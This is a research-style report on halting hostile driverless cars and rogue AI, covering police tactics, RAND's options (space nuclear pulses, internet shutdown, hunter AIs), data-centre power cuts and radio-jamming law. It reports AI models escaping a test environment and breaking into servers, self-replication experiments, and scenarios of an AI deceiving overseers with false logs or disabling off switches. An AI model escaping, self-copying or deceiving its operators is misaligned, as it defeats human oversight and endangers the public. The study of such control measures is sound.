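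Police should not normally have to block a working Waymo. According to the company's guide, the car pulls over when it detects a police vehicle with flashing lights behind it, and stays there until the traffic stop is over. KGO-TV's *Waymo pulled over in San Bruno for making illegal U-turn; no driver* (2025) reports that officers in San Bruno, California, pulled one over in September 2025.

The response is not reliable, however. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* describes a Waymo that drove through traffic cones in 2026 and sped up. A passenger said a highway patrol car chased them and someone shouted "Stop Waymo", but the Waymo kept going and took an exit off the freeway. If an unhacked car can miss such an instruction, a car's failure to stop is weak evidence that hostile software is driving it.

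A blocked path can stop a car programmed to drive cautiously, even when nobody blocked it on purpose. In December 2025, three Waymos stopped on a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third had apparently stopped when it detected them. An employee had to come to the scene.

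An officer can sometimes drive the car manually. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that a highway patrol officer took over a stranded Waymo in August 2025, when a grass fire closed Interstate 280 at Woodside. According to Waymo's guide, its staff have to authorise manual driving, so this again requires the company's cooperation.

### Barriers, spike strips and boxing in

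A car that doesn't brake for a barrier has to lose its energy in the impact. A vehicle of mass *m* and speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

½*mv*²

so a 2.2-tonne electric car carries about 210 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 850 at 100 km/h. Purpose-built barriers can absorb more than this. In one test under the American standard ASTM F2656, a 6.8-tonne lorry hits the barrier at 80 km/h, with about 1,700 kilojoules, and may penetrate no more than a metre if the barrier is to get the best rating.

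Hitting a barrier is dangerous for anyone inside the car. A car that hits a rigid barrier at 50 km/h and whose front crumples by 70 centimetres decelerates at an average of nearly 140 metres per second squared, about 20 times as hard as in emergency braking. Airbags and seat belts help, but a barrier that is acceptable for stopping an empty robotaxi may kill a passenger in a hijacked one.

A barrier must also leave no room for a vehicle to drive round it. In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, an attacker drove a pickup truck along the pavement, past a police car that was blocking Bourbon Street, and killed 14 people. The Waymo on Interstate 280 had also headed for a gap, but it abandoned that route when the police closed the gap. Permanent bollards can close a pavement as well as a road, but they protect only places that planners have chosen in advance.

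Spike strips are easier to move. Their hollow spikes puncture the tyres and let the air out gradually, so the driver keeps some control. The strips do not stop the motor, and a car can travel some distance on flat tyres or bare rims. Police1 reports a 68-mile chase in Washington state in which officers tried spike strips several times before an officer ended it by knocking the car into a spin.

An officer laying a spike strip may have to stand near the path of a speeding car, and Dallas's police department stopped using the strips in 2012 because of this danger. Knocking a car into a spin is risky for its occupants and for people nearby. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that at least 30 people had died since 2016 after police used that manoeuvre.

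A normal robotaxi that drove over a spike strip might detect the loss of tyre pressure and pull over, but hostile software could keep driving. The punctured tyres would eventually slow the car, but until then it would steer less well and need more distance to stop.

Police can also box a car in by surrounding it with their own vehicles and slowing down together. If the car keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, the police don't have to touch it. If the leading police car brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, the group stops in about 7 seconds and 50 metres.

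If the car does not avoid collisions, the police have to brake against its motor. The first contact can be light, because all the vehicles are moving at nearly the same speed. Suppose the hostile car weighs 2 tonnes and pushes with a force of 10 kilonewtons, enough to accelerate it at 5 metres per second squared. A 2-tonne police car in front of it that could brake at 7 metres per second squared on its own resists with 14 kilonewtons. The net force of 4 kilonewtons slows the two cars at only 1 metre per second squared, so they need nearly 100 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A second police car braking beside the first, also against the hostile car's front, would shorten this to about 32 metres.

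This calculation assumes that the hostile car pushes straight ahead. It could also swerve into the vehicles boxing it in from the sides, which have police officers in them. The risk to those officers is much greater at motorway speeds or if the hostile vehicle is a heavy lorry. The encounter on Interstate 280 provides little evidence about that risk, because the Waymo backed off without touching anyone.

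A collision may also trigger other safety functions. According to Waymo's guide, its car brakes to a stop after detecting a collision, and the electric propulsion is disabled if an airbag deploys. Hostile driving software could omit the braking, but it might have more difficulty preventing the propulsion cutoff, which is built into the underlying Jaguar. However, a light impact may not set off an airbag.

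## A rogue AI spread across many computers: RAND's three options

A police roadblock stops one vehicle, but any copies of the AI controlling it on other computers can keep running and may take over another car. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. A program with the right access can copy both to a new machine.

### Why a single surviving copy matters

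In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, imagines an AI spreading as a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. People would have to interrupt every copy at once, "device by device by device".

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive. If those ten double in number every day, there will be 1,000 again within a week.

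Stopping every copy of the AI may not end all the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and other systems may already have acted on what the AI produced. For example, deleting the AI would not stop a car that had already received its destination.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, warned that an AI could rent computing power from an outside company, where its developer could not switch it off. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the incident on extremely lax security and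 said the models had done what their training rewarded.

It is harder for an AI to copy itself without help. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread across cheap household devices. After the researchers removed the main security barrier, a large model called GLM-5.2 set up a working AI on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that no small model completed the process alone.

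Household devices are also slow. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a medium-sized model on 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a 1,000-word answer would take nearly an hour. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

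### The emergency in RAND's paper

Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 assumes a far worse situation than any of these. In its scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and the authorities have concluded that it threatens an imminent catastrophe. The AI can act through machines as well as computers, and it can survive without people to maintain it. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggest "wild options" for such an emergency without considering whether they would work.

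The paper examines three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. It leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local steps such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks. Vermeer also set aside conventional strikes on power stations and computers, as well as high-power microwave weapons, because they would be hard to use worldwide. The analysis draws on published studies and rough estimates, not experiments.

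### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse with three parts. The first, E1, is fast and intense and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. E2 resembles the effects of lightning. E3 is slower, lasts longer and can do catastrophic damage to power grids. Vermeer focuses on E1 because it is the greatest threat to computers.

E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. A bigger bomb would add little, because the peak field levels off above a certain yield. A windowless, metal-sided building with 20 decibels of shielding would cut the field inside to 5,000 volts per metre. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against E1. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do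 without setting one off.

The strongest part of the pulse covers a fairly small area. The bomb generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground. The pulse can then reach more than 1 million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the peak. The contiguous United States is about 8 million square kilometres, so exposing all of it to a field that strong would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100.

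The paper also considers covering a tenth of the world's land. If *A* is the total land area, *f* the fraction to cover and *a* the area that each explosion covers strongly, the number of explosions is

*fA* / *a*

A tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land is 15 million, and dividing that by 100,000 square kilometres per explosion gives 150 explosions. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the affected areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. If they were circles, they would have to overlap to cover a large region, which would take at least 21% more explosions, or about 180. Covering all the world's land would take more than 1,800.

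The one-tenth figure is only an example, and far fewer explosions might be enough to hit data centres at known locations. The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs time to recover before another can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long the pauses would have to be, and a rogue AI could use them to copy itself to places the pulses had not yet reached.

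Even a successful attack could leave people worse off than the AI. Damage to power grids might stop computers that had survived E1, but people would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first. Other countries might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met, especially for a worldwide attack.

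### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks under separate control. Vermeer considers disrupting three parts of it: the shared routing system, through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach; the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses; and exchange points, the buildings where many networks connect and pass traffic to each other.

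If the companies that run the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But no published list of these companies exists, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might restore the routes, and a capable AI might find others through smaller networks.

The domain name system looks easier to control, because 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory, and nine of them are based in the United States. But these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers keep temporary copies of recent entries. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the directory, so the shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

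Disconnecting the physical links would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, links within countries and companies' private cables would still carry the rest.

Even a partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so copying it would take over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But sending a 1,000-byte instruction would take less than a thousandth of a second even at the slower speed. Slow connections would therefore slow the copying of large models much more than they would slow cooperation between copies already in place.

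Shutting down the internet would also severely harm people. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety and traffic control among the functions that depend on it. For robotaxis, a shutdown would have the same drawbacks as jamming every car's data link at once.

### Containing the AI and removing it

None of these shutdown methods would delete the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. This problem is central to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a newer study by a peer reviewer of the RAND paper. It treats containing an AI and neutralising it as separate tasks, and warns that lifting the restrictions too early would undo the containment. For example, an AI might hide pieces of itself on household devices and reassemble them when the connections returned.

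Replacing the computers and network equipment would remove almost all doubt that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. They would probably be tempted to reconnect as soon as the AI seemed to be gone.

### Programs that compete with or hunt the AI

Vermeer's third option is to use AI tools against the rogue AI. One idea, from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same computers as the AI and use up their processing power. If the vermin took 90% of a computer's capacity, the AI might run at a tenth of its normal speed, and so might all the other software on that computer, including a hospital's patient records system.

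A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could do less damage to other software, but it would have to recognise copies that were hiding or changing. Both tools would also have to break into computers that the rogue AI had occupied and might have secured.

The harder problem is keeping the hunter under control. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an AI with no restrictions, but one with equal freedom could become a rogue AI too. Vermeer suggests the hunter might make up for its restrictions with more computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered devices. An off switch would also help people control either tool, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

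Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The paper reports no prototype or test of either tool. In experiments, text planted on web pages has halted some AI agents, but only those that read it. A hunter, however, would have to find agents that were avoiding detection.

The two studies also differ on when to use these tools. In Vermeer's example of a combined strategy, the AI tools go first, an internet shutdown follows, and nuclear explosions are the last resort. Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue AI first, because the tools cannot immediately cut it off from the power, networks and computers it needs. But a hunter that spreads over the internet cannot reach disconnected computers. People might have to reconnect them in small groups and check each group before reconnecting the next.

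### Cutting power to a data centre

Vermeer acknowledges that if the authorities know where the AI is running, cutting the power there would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by a research group at Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines how this would work in the United States for a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. In its example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data centre space. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the company false activity logs. The model's original developer cannot switch it off.

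Cutting the electricity is the last of six steps in their plan. The first five are to monitor the AI, revoke its access to accounts and networks, shut down the model, shut down the building and force internet companies to disconnect it. Each can fail, and a capable AI might cause several to fail by deceiving the people in charge.

Cutting the grid connection may not work either, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost the grid. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a court order. None of this would help if the AI could move to other computers before the order took effect.

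In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

Gruetzemacher's study sorts responses into three classes and includes the local measures that Vermeer left out. The mildest class affects at most one data centre, the second restricts networks, computing facilities or robots more widely, and the third shuts down essential infrastructure such as electricity. Governments should move up a class only when the harm from the AI is comparable to the harm the response would cause. A partial internet shutdown belongs in the second class, while nuclear pulses would have effects like those of the third.

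Local action can also clear many small devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, an earlier and simpler worm, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. The figure was 74% among customers who were not notified. Kimwolf, a more recent network of infected devices, reached more than 2 million. Removing 92% of those infections would still leave more than 160,000 devices from which an AI could spread again.

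### Driverless cars in RAND's exercises

In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, which began in spring 2025, participants learned of a fictional cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they found out that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, and would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. They also wanted plans for neutralising dangerous vehicles, drones and robots that would work no matter who was behind the attack.

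Smith and colleagues report that suggestions for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group warned that officials might be unable to trust their own phones and networks. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

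These discussions show what experienced people would want to do in an emergency, but they did not test whether those measures would work. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread worldwide, so the exercises provide no evidence of how likely that is.

A machine could also be designed to stop unless people keep renewing its permission to run. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from systems under human control, enforced by hardware that software cannot override. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a similar 2024 proposal for AI chips from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

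If permissions lasted 24 hours, a hijacked driverless car could keep driving for up to a day after its operator refused to renew its permission. With five-minute permissions, the car would stop much sooner, but a deliberate internet shutdown could stop every such car, as it could with a cut-off that needs constant contact.

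## Radio law: the ban on jamming and the exception for drones

RAND's scenarios involve national emergencies, but a city police force that wants to stop one dangerous car has to follow ordinary law. In the United States, federal law forbids local police from jamming the car's data link. In December 2025, Congress created an exception that lets trained local officers jam drones, but it covers only aircraft.

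### What American law forbids

CommLawCenter (2020), a law-firm blog, summarises the three main provisions of the Communications Act. Section 301 prohibits radio transmissions without permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates civilian radio. Section 302(b) prohibits making, importing, selling or using devices that can cause harmful interference to authorised radio communications. Section 333 prohibits wilful or malicious interference with those communications.

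Someone who switches on a jammer beside a road will usually break all three provisions by transmitting without a licence, using an illegal device and interfering with licensed stations, such as mobile network masts. A good motive does not help, because section 333 covers deliberate as well as malicious interference.

The FCC (2020) says in a public alert that the ban has no exemption for use in a business, classroom, home or vehicle. Advertising jammers or selling them to consumers is also illegal. The FCC (2012) told one person who had offered a jammer on Craigslist, a classified ads site, that posting the advertisement alone broke the law.

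Offenders risk fines, seizure of the jammer and prison. A first criminal conviction under section 501 of the Communications Act can bring up to a year in prison. A separate law against interfering with satellite signals, including GPS, allows up to ten years. An old FCC advisory put the maximum civil fine at $112,500 for a single act, but the limit rises with inflation.

Sellers can face far larger fines. Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Jammer Enforcement Actions at FCC* describes a proposed fine of $34,912,500 against C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese company that marketed 285 models of jammer in the United States over the internet. That is $122,500 per model. The blog post says the company is unlikely ever to pay.

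### Two drivers with jammers

A jammer meant to affect only one device can also disrupt others. In August 2012, a driver near Newark Liberty International Airport in New Jersey was using a GPS jammer to stop an employer from tracking a company pickup truck. The jammer interfered with a landing system the airport was testing, whose ground receivers check GPS signals and send corrections to approaching aircraft.

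After the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) complained, an FCC agent used direction-finding equipment to trace the signal to the truck. The driver handed over the jammer, and in 2013 the FCC proposed a fine of $31,875. The jammer only needed to block a tracker inside the truck, but its signal also reached outside.

A commuter in Florida used a phone jammer to stop other drivers from talking on their phones. The carrier MetroPCS noticed interference at its masts along a motorway near Tampa during the morning and evening rush hours. When sheriff's deputies stopped the car in 2013, their own radios lost contact with the dispatcher as they approached it. The FCC proposed a fine of $48,000. Police who jammed a hostile car from the roadside could also lose radio contact if their radios used the affected frequencies.

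### Why federal agencies are exempt and city police are not

Federal agencies can jam a signal without breaking section 333. The FCC explained why in a ruling about drones, *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2 July 2026). Section 333 prohibits any "person" from interfering, and the act's definition of a person includes individuals and corporations but does not mention governments. American courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress has shown that it meant otherwise.

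The FCC found nothing to overturn that presumption. Congress had exempted federal equipment from a related law in 1968, when it already knew that the armed forces used jammers. Nothing in the records from 1990, when Congress passed section 333, suggests that it wanted to stop them from using jammers.

State and local governments differ because the act's licensing rules clearly apply to them. The FCC considers it unlikely that Congress would have applied the ordinary interference rules to them but allowed them to jam. The FCC had already warned police departments in 2014 that they had no exemption.

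Federal agents need a legal basis for jamming even when section 333 does not apply to them. The government manages its own radio frequencies through a separate system. According to the FCC's alert, federal law enforcement may use jammers only in limited cases that other statutes authorise.

### The exception for drones

Until 2018, even federal agents risked breaking the law by stopping a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026) explains that intercepting a drone's signals could violate wiretapping law and that hacking into its controls could violate computer-crime law. Destroying a drone could also be a crime because it is legally an aircraft. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from several of these laws when they protect certain sites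 from drones.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gave similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. Its text is now part of the U.S. Code section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. Qualified officers may track a drone by intercepting its control signals, and may warn its operator. They may also disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate it, and use reasonable force to disable or destroy it.

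They may take these steps only against a credible threat to people, property, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons. The local powers expire on 31 December 2031, three months after the federal ones.

The 2026 football World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July. By 20 June, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at venues in the 11 American host cities, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take* (2026). That is about 60 a day if the count began with the tournament. Drone operators who entered this airspace without permission risked fines of up to $100,000, confiscation or prosecution, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An incursion is not necessarily an attack, and the count does not show how many drones officers jammed.

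The two departments issued the detailed rules for the new powers on 1 July, with less than three weeks of the tournament left. The rules normally require 30 days' notice of an operation, so an agency that gave notice that day could not have started until 31 July, after the final, unless it could justify a shorter period.

Local officers could also take part as federal deputies on the FBI's own counter-drone teams, and the FBI had already been training some of them for this role. Equipment needed clearance too. *FCC Clears Drone Counter System To Deploy At World Cup* (Cole, 2026) reports that in May the FCC told an Israeli company that FCC rules did not prevent law enforcement from using its system at the World Cup, but that other events might need waivers.

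The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI's school gave priority to the host cities and had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so about one in 400 had a trained officer. The 46 agencies averaged 1.3 trained officers each, so most could not have guarded a site around the clock without help.

### Conditions for jamming a drone

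Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots can qualify through a free online course. To jam a drone, an officer must complete a two-week residential course, or a shorter one for prison work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) also requires a drone pilot's certificate, and the certified officer must operate the jammer in person. A superior may not order the officer to use it if the officer judges that the threat is not credible or that jamming would be disproportionate. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not use it against a drone.

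Federal agencies keep one list of approved types of technology and another of approved models. According to MeriTalk's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security expected the first list to include jamming and taking over a drone's control signals. MeriTalk does not name high-power microwaves, although the list may grow. Every model that transmits must pass an interference assessment before it joins the second list. An FCC (2026) waiver lets manufacturers import listed models and sell them to qualified agencies.

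The agencies also need permission to transmit. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) grants it for listed models, but only for 180 days from 2 July 2026. Unless the FCC renews it, it will expire around 29 December, five years before the agencies' powers do.

The federal regulations set deadlines before and after each jamming operation:

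| Time | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | Notify federal law enforcement, aviation and radio authorities through one online portal |
| 7 days before | Submit an operations plan that a lawyer has reviewed |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on | Notify the FAA |
| Within 48 hours afterwards | Report the threat, the equipment and its effects |
| Within 180 days | Delete records of the drone's communications, unless an exception applies |
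| For at least 6 years | Keep a record of how it used its powers |

Agencies may give shorter notice if 30 days is not feasible. A prison or other permanent site can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year. If a drone poses an imminent risk to life, an agency that already has certified officers and approved equipment may act first and send the missing notifications within two hours.

Before jamming, the officer needs current evidence that the particular drone is a threat. A history of drones at the same place is not enough. The officer has to choose the least disruptive method that works, and must not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does, taking into account falling debris and disruption to communications.

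Under the privacy rules, officers may intercept a drone's communications only as far as they need to counter the threat. They must delete irrelevant material they pick up by accident, and may not use the powers just to monitor or disrupt a lawful protest. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 for each violation, or the suspension of its powers.

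Cameras, microphones and radar can detect drones without the act's special powers. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* that the Justice Department clarified in early December 2026 which detection technologies police can use without violating surveillance laws, but that the approved ways of stopping a drone remain limited.

### A gap in the act

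The SAFER SKIES Act exempts qualified local officers from laws on wiretapping, computer crime, satellite interference and the destruction of aircraft. It does not mention section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans wilful interference with radio communications. An officer could therefore violate section 333 by jamming a drone, even with Congress's permission to jam it.

The FCC tried to close this gap in its July ruling. Under Supreme Court decisions, someone who acts as the federal government's agent shares its immunity, unless the agent exceeds the authority granted or the government had no right to grant it. The FCC argued that local officers qualify because the federal government trains them, approves their equipment, receives their reports and audits their work.

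CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry, asked the FCC in August to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption that Congress chose not to include, and that local police act independently rather than as federal agents. It also wants stronger protection for mobile networks, including a requirement for police to notify or coordinate with affected companies before using a jammer. The final round of written comments closed on 29 September.

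The Code of Federal Regulations partly supports both sides. Local agencies act under their own certified authority, and federal officials review their plans without approving or rejecting them, which fits CTIA's description of the agencies as independent bodies. But the FBI can order an agency to postpone an operation that conflicts with a federal one, and can suspend an officer's certificate.

The FCC also left open the argument that the SAFER SKIES Act created an implied exception to section 333. Courts are reluctant to infer such exceptions, but it would be odd for Congress to authorise officers to interfere with a drone's radio signals and leave it illegal for them to do so.

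### Could police jam a driverless car?

The powers in the SAFER SKIES Act apply only to "unmanned aircraft" and the equipment that controls them. The Defense Department's power, in a section of the U.S. Code with the same title, has the same limit. So does the Energy Department's power to protect nuclear sites, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. If a driverless truck launched a swarm of drones at a stadium, a certified officer could jam the drones under these powers, but not the truck.

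Section 333 would still apply to a city police officer who jammed the truck's data link, but not to a federal agent. The agent could still violate the law on satellite interference by jamming the truck's satellite navigation, or computer-crime law by taking over its computer. Both laws have exceptions for "lawfully authorized" protective work by law enforcement, but the authorisation has to come from elsewhere. Congress expressly lifted both laws for action against drones, which suggests that it did not want agents to rely on those general exceptions.

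Local officers might share a federal agency's immunity if they worked under its control. In its ruling, the FCC accepts this for people who help federal agencies stop drones, if the agency controls the equipment, takes responsibility for its use and supervises the operator. The same reasoning could apply to a car, but the FCC has not ruled on that, and a local force would have to bring in a federal agency while the car was still moving.

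Asking the mobile network to disconnect the car's SIM card may be simpler. This cuts the link without a jammer, leaves other people's phones working and does not violate the ban on interference. The police would need to know which SIM card the car uses, or which cards if it can switch between networks. Against the car itself, disconnection has the same limits as jamming the link.

Congress could write a similar exception for ground vehicles, but some of the drone rules would fit poorly. Police could not give thirty days' notice of a hijacked car, as they can for a football match, so they would depend almost entirely on the emergency procedure. They would also need to alert the car's operator and nearby mobile networks instead of air traffic control. The duty to weigh disruption to communications would matter more on a busy street.

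Researchers face restrictions too. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026) explains when organisations outside the federal government may test jammers against drones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the tester must control both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and must not cause harmful interference to anyone else. Even if the FCC extended the ruling to cars, a robotaxi company would need a private network or a shielded room for a realistic test, because it doesn't control the public mobile network its cars use.

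### Britain and the European Union

Britain bans jamming in much the same way. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use radio equipment without a licence or exemption, and a separate offence to use any apparatus to interfere with radio communications. Deliberate interference can bring up to two years in prison.

British police have a broader exception than American police. Part III of the Police Act 1997 allows senior officers to authorise interference with property or radio communications if this is necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and is proportionate. In 2021 Parliament extended this power to certain offences involving drones, but the original power is not limited to particular kinds of machine, so it could in principle cover a driverless car on its way to an attack. Police mostly use Part III for covert surveillance, such as planting listening devices, so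 jamming a moving car would be unusual.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains offences of possessing, making, importing or supplying electronic devices for use in vehicle theft, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offences cover signal jammers and devices that relay a car key's signal. They are aimed at theft, so they add little to the law on stopping a hostile car.

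The European Union regulates the sale of radio equipment, while its member states decide who may use a jammer. The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 requires equipment to avoid harmful interference. Jammers are designed to interfere, so they cannot meet that requirement, and companies cannot lawfully sell them on the ordinary market. The directive does not apply to equipment that the authorities use exclusively for public security, defence or criminal law enforcement.

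Member states can set the remaining rules themselves. French law, for example, prohibits importing, advertising, selling, owning or using jammers, except for the purposes of public order, national defence and security, or the justice system. Like the British power, this exception depends on the purpose of the jamming and is not limited to aircraft. French police would still need a lawful reason to jam a particular car.

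### Which countermeasures count as radio

American, British and EU rules all place the upper limit of radio at a frequency of 3,000 gigahertz. The frequency of a wave is

*c* / λ

where *c* is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength. A typical car radar works at about 77 gigahertz, well inside the limit. Many lidars use infrared light with a wavelength of 905 nanometres, which corresponds to about 331,000 gigahertz, or 110 times the limit. A false radar echo is therefore a radio transmission, but a false lidar reflection is not.

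A microwave beam carries no message, but it still needs permission under section 301, which covers the transmission of "energy" as well as communications. A beam that stalled an engine without disturbing any radio might not violate section 333, because an engine controller is not a radio station. In practice, though, the beam could easily disrupt a phone in the car or a receiver farther down the road.

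The table shows how American radio law applies to each method when local police use it against a car.

| Method | Does radio law restrict it? | Other law that may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the data link | Yes | – |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Yes | Satellite interference |
| Sending false radar echoes | Yes | Damage and injury |
| High-power microwaves | Yes | Damage and injury |
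| Stop command from the operator | No, if it uses a licensed network normally | Computer crime, if someone forges the command |
| Laser aimed at a lidar or camera | No | Eye safety, damage and injury |
| Mirrors and printed signs | No | Road safety and traffic signs |
| Barriers, spike strips and boxing in | No | Police powers and use of force |

A laser or mirror that creates a phantom obstacle may have the same effect on a car as a false radar echo, but only the radar echo requires the FCC's permission, a difference that has little to do with safety.

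## Police powers, force and liability when a driverless vehicle is stopped

A police officer with a lawful device still needs a legal reason to use it against a vehicle on a public road. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures of people and their property. The leading cases concern human drivers who fled police, and no court appears to have applied them to a forcible stop of a driverless car.

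### When a stop counts as a seizure

In October 1984, a man named Brower died when the stolen car he was driving hit a police roadblock after a chase of about 20 miles. His heirs alleged that the police had parked an unlit 18-wheel lorry across both lanes behind a bend and pointed a patrol car's headlights at him as he approached. An appeals court ruled that the police had not "seized" Brower, because he could have stopped at any time before the crash.

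In *Brower v. Inyo County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling and held that police seize a person when they end the person's freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied". A roadblock meets this test because it stops the car by impact if the driver does not brake. If a fleeing driver loses control and crashes while a police car pursues with flashing lights, there is no seizure, because the police did not intend to stop the driver that way.

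If police stall an occupied car with a microwave beam, that would probably count as a seizure, because they intended the beam to stop the car and it did. It is less clear whether a beam that reaches the car but fails to stop it would also count. A 1991 decision, excerpted in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, requires either physical force, "however slight", or submission to an officer's authority. No court appears to have decided whether radio energy counts as physical force.

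A seizure is unlawful only if it is unreasonable. Brower's heirs could seek damages for his death because they alleged that the police had set up the roadblock in a way likely to kill him. The U.S. Supreme Court added that the police would not have been liable for his death if they had merely lacked a good reason for the stop and Brower had driven into a roadblock he could have stopped for. That argument would be much weaker against a robotaxi passenger, who usually cannot brake.

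### How much force is reasonable

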